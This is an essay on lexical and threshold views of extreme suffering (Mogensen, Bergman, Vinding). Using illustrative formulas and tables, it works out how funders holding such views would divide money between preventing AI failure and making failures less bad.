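Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas leads some people to find it plausible that no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering. Omelas is a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a filthy room. Most citizens accept this, but a few walk away. Mogensen thinks we sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child and they refuse to be complicit, even though leaving does not help her. When he imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country and that rescuing her would happen to destroy Omelas, he no longer feels that her suffering must end whatever the consequences.

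The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that the child's suffering, though horrific, is mild compared with the worst possible, so a defender could set the threshold far beyond it. The reply also points out that destroying a city involves other evils. A cleaner test would be whether to create the child and the happy citizens together, starting with no people. These corrections to the example are fair, but they remove the support the story seemed to give the threshold view.

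Mogensen thinks the view's greatest drawback is that it appears to make human extinction desirable, since some future life will almost certainly be terrible enough. Ord raises a similar objection to negative utilitarianism, taken from the philosopher R. N. Smart: a strict negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even violently, because this would cause less suffering than everyday life does. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that classical utilitarians face a worse implication, since they would create any amount of extreme suffering if it made enough very happy people even happier.

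The threshold view doesn't imply that anyone should cause extinction. It ranks terrible lives against good ones, but doesn't settle how bad killing is or whether people may do whatever has the best results. Humanity might also abolish suffering, or prevent more of it than it causes. Bergman adds that nobody can permanently end all sentient life, that he values cooperation with people who disagree with him, and that irreversible acts need wide agreement among careful people.

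In one of the longest replies to Bergman, a philosopher accepts much of this but rejects the view because of how it ranks outcomes. The threshold view implies that a freak black hole painlessly swallowing the Earth would be better than a near-utopia of any size in which one person suffered beyond the threshold. He gives almost no credence to any view with that implication, while Bergman accepts that a single such life could make the whole world bad. The practical replies don't address this disagreement, because it would remain even if nobody could affect the outcome.

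### What each side has to give up

Anyone who rejects Mogensen's conclusion must reject at least one of his premises, and each has its own cost.

| Premise given up | Cost |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Some large number of tortured lives is still beyond outweighing |
| Transitivity | A could be better than B, and B than C, without A being better than C |
| Separability | Whether a new life makes things better can depend on lives in ancient Egypt |
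| Enough tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones | Enough barely bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony |
| Enough barely bad lives outweigh any good ones | Some lives are so good that they justify any number of barely bad ones |

Giving up completeness achieves little. If it takes ten billion lives of the worst suffering to reach an amount that can't be outweighed, that is still only one life in a billion billion, given an estimate of 10^28 future people that Mogensen cites. Incomplete preferences also lead to their own paradoxes, which Johan Gustafsson and others have studied. Mogensen says he can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity.

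Lexical total utilitarianism, which also uses pairs, rejects the last premise in the table. The first number now measures how well a life goes in deep and important ways, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second measures trivial pleasures and pains. Suppose an excellent life is (1, 0), a tortured life is (−1, 0) and a barely bad life is (0, −1). Two excellent lives, one tortured life and a trillion barely bad ones add up to (1, −1,000,000,000,000), which counts as good. In this theory, excellent lives can outweigh torture, but no number of slight pleasures can. Bergman replies that a higher kind of happiness needn't cancel the worst suffering, because the two might not belong on the same level, and he is right that the mathematics doesn't require them to.

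People who use a finite exchange rate at every level of severity, and add up lives separately, are committed to the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. If an extreme hour counts as much as 10,000 mild ones, then 10,001 mild hours are worse than the extreme hour, and the same reasoning applies to lives. Some philosophers don't find this conclusion repugnant, and even those who do are judging a case with very large numbers, which people imagine badly.

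Defenders of a threshold have to deny that a greater number of victims can always make up for slightly milder suffering, or else let each further victim count for less. If they also refuse to ignore tiny risks of the worst suffering, they have to let those risks override every benefit. These problems seem worse to me than those of a finite rate, because they affect choices involving small numbers of people and everyday risks, where our judgment is at its best. Someone who would refuse Bergman's 70 years for any offer they can imagine can still avoid these problems by setting k for torture at many billions.

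## How lexical and threshold views change the split

For a funder's purposes, someone who sets k at many billions is almost the same as someone who sets it at infinity. An infinite k can't go straight into the formulas for prevention and softening, because it would make the value of any work that averts suffering infinite. Dividing both gains by k first leaves their order unchanged. One unit of effort is then worth:

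prevention: a·Pf·G/k + c·a·Ps·S

softening: b·Ps·S

As k grows, the happiness term shrinks toward zero and the suffering terms don't change. A funder with a lexical view therefore ignores the size of the good future and compares only c·a with b, the fractions by which the next unit of prevention and the next unit of softening, respectively, cut expected severe suffering.

Happiness still breaks ties between options that avert the same amount of suffering. Suppose that c is 0 and that the foundation with $10 million runs out of useful softening projects after spending $3 million. Neither kind of work would avert any more suffering, so the remaining $7 million should go to prevention because it secures happiness. On the absolute view, where happiness counts for nothing, the foundation would have no reason to prefer prevention to any other harmless use of the money.

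Prevention can also get a share of the budget by averting suffering. Suppose that, at equal spending, a is ten times b, as Christiano guessed, and c is 0.05. A unit of prevention then averts half as much severe suffering as a unit of softening. Softening should get the whole budget if returns are constant, four times as much as prevention if returns grow with the square root of spending, and twice as much if they are logarithmic. The next table gives prevention's share of the budget on a lexical view for other values of c.

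| Cross-effect (c) | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 1% |
| 0 or less | 0% | 0% |

With logarithmic returns, a lexical funder who thinks c is 1 and a funder with a k of 100 who thinks c is 0 both give prevention 91% of their money, despite their ethical disagreement.

### Thresholds of intensity and of amount

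On a threshold view the comparison is the same, except that only suffering beyond the threshold has absolute priority, so the funder has to estimate b and c again for that suffering alone. Prevention might avert much mild suffering in worker programs but add a little extreme suffering through near misses. Then c could be positive on a lexical view and negative on a threshold view.

The effect of a threshold on the split depends on whether it measures the intensity of suffering or the total amount. With a threshold of amount, making a severe failure half as bad is no longer worth the same as making it half as likely. Suppose the threshold is 450 million units of suffering in the whole world and a severe failure contains a billion. Halving the suffering leaves the world above the threshold, but cutting it by 60% brings the world below it. A threshold of intensity instead favors making the worst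 experiences milder, even if just as many minds suffer for just as long.

Past human and animal suffering has probably already exceeded any threshold on the world's total suffering, unless that threshold is very high. Preventing further suffering would then have absolute priority, and the threshold view would work like a lexical one.

*Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) describes a view that combines intensity and duration. On this view, suffering crosses the threshold when it becomes unbearable, meaning that the sufferer is unable to consent to it. A constant pain might be endurable for a while and unbearable later. The threshold applies to the sufferer's state rather than to the stimulus. Touching something at 200°C for a split second may cause no suffering, whereas prolonged contact with something at 100°C would be far worse.

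This view has strange consequences for digital minds. A worker program might find its condition bearable for a day but cross the threshold in its tenth year. Restarting it every morning without its memories could count as a fail-safe measure, even though it would run for just as many hours. A designer could also build a program that consents to anything, however bad it feels. A threshold based on actual consent would not count any of that program's suffering, so defenders of the view would need to say what the program would consent to if nobody had tampered with it.

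### Where the threshold falls

Suppose all the suffering in severe failures has an intensity of 60 on a scale where 100 is the worst possible, and k is 100 for any suffering below the threshold. With logarithmic returns and Christiano's other guesses, softening's share depends on the threshold as follows.

| Threshold | Exchange rate that applies | Share if c = 0 | Share if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
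| 80 | 100 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | infinite | 100% | 67% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 redirects most of the budget, although no forecast about AI has changed.

The first row holds only if the funder is certain that no severe failure would contain suffering above 80. Let q be the probability that a severe failure crosses that threshold. If prevention and softening affect those failures in the same proportions as other severe failures, a unit of prevention cuts the expected suffering beyond the threshold by c·a·q·Ps·S, and a unit of softening cuts it by b·q·Ps·S. Both amounts are proportional to q, so any q above zero gives the same split, whether the funder puts it at one in a billion or at 100%.

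Raising the threshold restores a finite trade-off only if the new threshold is beyond anything a failed AI could produce, or if the funder ignores small chances. It also changes which failures the funder should target. At a threshold of 50, the main concern might be ordinary worker programs, while at 95 it might be AIs that torture minds to carry out threats.

### The approach to the threshold

On Bergman's version of the threshold view, the ratio rises without limit as suffering nears the threshold, instead of jumping from 100 to infinity. He starts with a measurable quantity that rises with suffering, such as the activity of neurons that signal pain, and a similar one for happiness. His schedule gives the amount of happiness, measured this way, that would make up for each amount of suffering, as judged by a perfectly informed person who cares only about their own experiences. Bergman considers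 the rise in the ratio the radical part of his view, because outweighing some suffering below the threshold would already take a number of happy lives too large for anyone to write down.

A simple schedule of this kind is

k = 1/(1 − s)

where s is severity as a share of the threshold. (This s has nothing to do with the one used earlier for suffering in successful futures.) The ratio is 10 when s is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. With k* at 1,000 and logarithmic returns, softening's share passes through about 1%, 9% and 50%. Half the budget has moved before any suffering reaches the threshold.

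How early the money moves depends on the shape of the curve, which Bergman does not specify. The table adds a steeper curve and a gentler one, which also grow without limit.

| Severity (s) | Softening's share if k = 1/(1 − s) | If k = 1/(1 − s)² | If k = 1 + ln(1/(1 − s)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.9999 | 91% | 99.999% | 1.0% |

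On the gentle schedule, softening wouldn't get half the budget until severity was closer to the threshold than any instrument could detect. A funder therefore learns very little from knowing that the ratio eventually becomes infinite. They need to know how large it is at the severity a failed AI would produce.

Bergman makes a related point by comparing three people's views of an hour of cluster headache. The first thinks nothing could outweigh it. The second would accept it for TREE(3) years of flourishing life, a finite number far too large to write out. The third would accept it for a single flourishing month. Bergman thinks the first two have much more in common with each other than with the third, and the model's results support this. If a severe failure consisted of such hours, and the model measured happiness and suffering in hours, the third person's k would be about 720. That person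 would give softening 42% of the budget at c = 0, while the first two would give it the whole budget, to within a fraction of a cent.

A real failure would presumably contain suffering of many severities, so the relevant k is the average over all its hours. Suppose that 99% of the hours have a severity of 0.5 and 1% have a severity of 0.9999. On the schedule 1/(1 − s), k is 2 for the first group and 10,000 for the second, and the average is about 102, nearly all of it due to the worst hours. A fail-safe measure that lowered the severity of those hours to 0.99 would make them only about 1% less severe, but the average would fall to about 3. Softening could therefore remove 97% of the badness without reducing the hours of suffering. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to reject this schedule, or at least to doubt that people can place suffering on it accurately enough to use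 it.

### Extreme suffering in successful futures

Preventing AI failure may not keep suffering below the threshold. Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* raises the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem". In a very large civilisation, even a small minority living in extreme and unrelenting suffering could number in the trillions, and Vinding asks whether any amount of purported goods could outweigh that. On a threshold view no amount could, so this future would be worse than an empty universe.

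Prevention could still be worth funding if failures contain more extreme suffering on average. Suppose that one failure in 100 is severe and that each severe failure has 10^20 victims beyond the threshold. The average failure then has 10^18. If prevention removes failures evenly and adds no near misses, its cross-effect on suffering beyond the threshold depends on the number of victims in the average successful future:

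| Victims beyond the threshold in a successful future | Cross-effect (c) | Prevention's share, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (a trillion) | almost 1 | 91% |
| 10^16 | 0.99 | 91% |
| 10^18 | 0 | 0% |
| 10^19 | −9 | 0% |

A trillion victims hardly change the split, because failure is so much worse than success on average. Even someone who regards every likely form of success as a catastrophe could still give 91% of the money to making success more likely.

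When c is −0.01, a funder with a k below 10,000 can judge that the happiness prevention secures makes up for the extra suffering. If k is infinite, no amount of happiness can make up for it, so even the smallest increase in suffering makes prevention harmful on balance. Such a funder would do more good by funding softening, or by funding work to remove extreme suffering from futures that are otherwise good.

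### When any small chance takes priority

Bergman gives absolute priority to any reduction in the chance of extreme suffering. With constant returns, this means a tiny change in c can move the entire budget. If softening is a tenth as effective as prevention, all the money goes to softening when c is 0.0999 and to prevention when c is 0.1001. No amount of happiness would change either allocation. This sensitivity is much less alarming with diminishing returns, because the funder would split the money almost evenly in both cases.

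If a funder can say only that c lies between −0.1 and 0.3, prevention might avert three times as much severe suffering as softening, or it might add as much as softening averts. It seems reasonable to call this comparison undecided rather than tied, because a slightly better softening project would break a tie but wouldn't settle this comparison. If neither choice is wrong, the funder may then choose by looking at happiness, which favours prevention. A lexical view combined with this much uncertainty about c could therefore lead to much the same budget as a k of 1.

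Ignoring chances below some cutoff also lets happiness affect the split, but the result depends on what the cutoff applies to. In the running example, one unit of softening lowers the chance of severe failure from 0.1% to 0.0999%, a change of one in a million. A donor who ignores any smaller change would give absolute priority to a gift that pays for a whole unit but see no value in one that pays for half a unit. A thousand such donors might each decline to give half a unit, although together they could have cut the risk by more than a third if returns held up. It makes more sense to apply the cutoff to the probability of severe failure, which at 0.1% is well above one in a million.

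### What holders of these views recommend

Michael Huemer objects that lexical priority for extreme suffering would require us to spend everything on a narrow range of projects aimed directly at it. Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, replies that the objection confuses the best use of the next dollar with the best use of every dollar. If humanity put large amounts of resources into today's best causes, other causes would become more promising. Useful work includes research in many fields and efforts to improve values, cooperation and political skill. Someone who hasn't yet found the best cause has reason to explore several, and even a single cause, such as preventing AI conflict, requires a wide range of knowledge.

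This is a good reply, and the model already includes it as diminishing returns. But on its own it doesn't guarantee funding for prevention, which would get none if it averted no extreme suffering and other work still could.

In another reply, Vinding notes that someone can give extreme suffering lexical priority over mild suffering and also give similarly strong priority to preventing other bad things, such as rights violations or premature death. AI failure could kill everyone alive. A funder who put those deaths on the same level as extreme suffering would have a strong reason to fund prevention even if c were 0 and future happiness counted for nothing.

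Someone can also arrive at lexical priorities without believing in infinite ratios. If the badness of suffering rises much faster than its intensity, one case of the most extreme suffering might be worse than all the mild suffering that could physically exist. Or someone might expect so much extreme suffering in the future that no possible amount of mild suffering could be worse. These arguments compare extreme and mild suffering, but Vinding suggests that the philosopher Lars Bergström holds a similar view about good and bad, since Bergström thinks nothing realistic could counterbalance the bad.

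Tomasik (2013), in *Three types of negative utilitarianism*, wasn't troubled that he couldn't choose between the pure, lexical-threshold and negative-leaning versions, because he thought all three had roughly the same practical conclusions. With k* at 1,000, c at 0 and logarithmic returns, this holds for a negative-leaning view with a k of a million, which gives softening 99.9% of the budget, but not for one with a k of 100, which gives it 9%.

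Vinding argues that lexical views don't require neglecting every being whose suffering seems mild, which is a common worry about them, because we are uncertain which beings can suffer in the lexically bad way. In Vinding's example, we can help either a billion small beings, each kind of which has a 10% chance of being able to suffer that way, or a million larger beings with a 51% chance. The expected number of beings capable of such suffering is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second, so the small beings should take priority by a factor of nearly 200. Rounding each probability to the nearest certainty would instead favour the larger beings.

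Worker programs in a failed AI's economy would resemble the small beings in that there could be enormous numbers of them and nobody knows what they would feel. So a funder with a high threshold can't dismiss by-product suffering just because most of it would probably be mild. Vinding adds that this uncertainty could make sharp-threshold and gradual-threshold views nearly indistinguishable in practice. He also warns against relying only on expected values when the probabilities behind them are unreliable. Any estimate of the probability that an unbuilt program can suffer extremely is highly unreliable.

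### Cooperating with people who value a flourishing future

Holders of these views generally want to work with people who care more about happiness, partly because everyone has something to gain. Sotala and Gloor describe preventing s-risks as the common interest of many value systems, and DiGiovanni argues that it ranks high enough on enough moral views to appeal to people who are unsure which view is right. The Center for Reducing Suffering compares reducing extinction risk to buying more tickets in a lottery whose outcomes include s-risks. In this analogy, reducing s-risks makes the tickets we already hold more valuable, whether or not we want more.

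People who share an aim can still disagree sharply about how much money it should get. In the running example, a funder with a k of 1 would welcome less suffering but give softening only 0.1% of the budget. *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks* suggests a shared portfolio, in which people work on the priorities of whichever value system their skills suit best. An alignment researcher who cares mainly about a flourishing future might spend a year on backup goals, if few others could do that work as well, while someone with a lexical view took on a task that the researcher valued more.

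Funders can make similar exchanges. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Why altruists should be cooperative* cites Ord's work on moral trade, in which people with different values each give something up so that both do better by their own values. Suppose a funder who values a flourishing future is about to pay for one unit of an alignment project that cuts the chance of failure by 1%, with a c of −0.1. A safer project would cut it by only 0.95%, with a c of 0.1. The first funder has little reason to switch. But a funder with a lexical view could offer to pay for an extra 0.053 units of the safer project, which would bring the total cut back up to 1%.

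The first funder would lose nothing. The original project would have raised expected severe suffering by 0.1%, and the safer one lowers it by 0.1%, so the lexical funder gets a 0.2% reduction from the switch. Spending the same 0.053 units directly on softening would have reduced it by about 0.005%, roughly a fortieth as much.

All these numbers are invented, but they don't have to be exact for the trade to beat direct softening. The safer project's c only has to be higher than the other's by more than about 0.005. The lexical funder has to be right about which of the two projects is safer, but doesn't need to know the cross-effect of alignment research as a whole, which nobody can estimate well.
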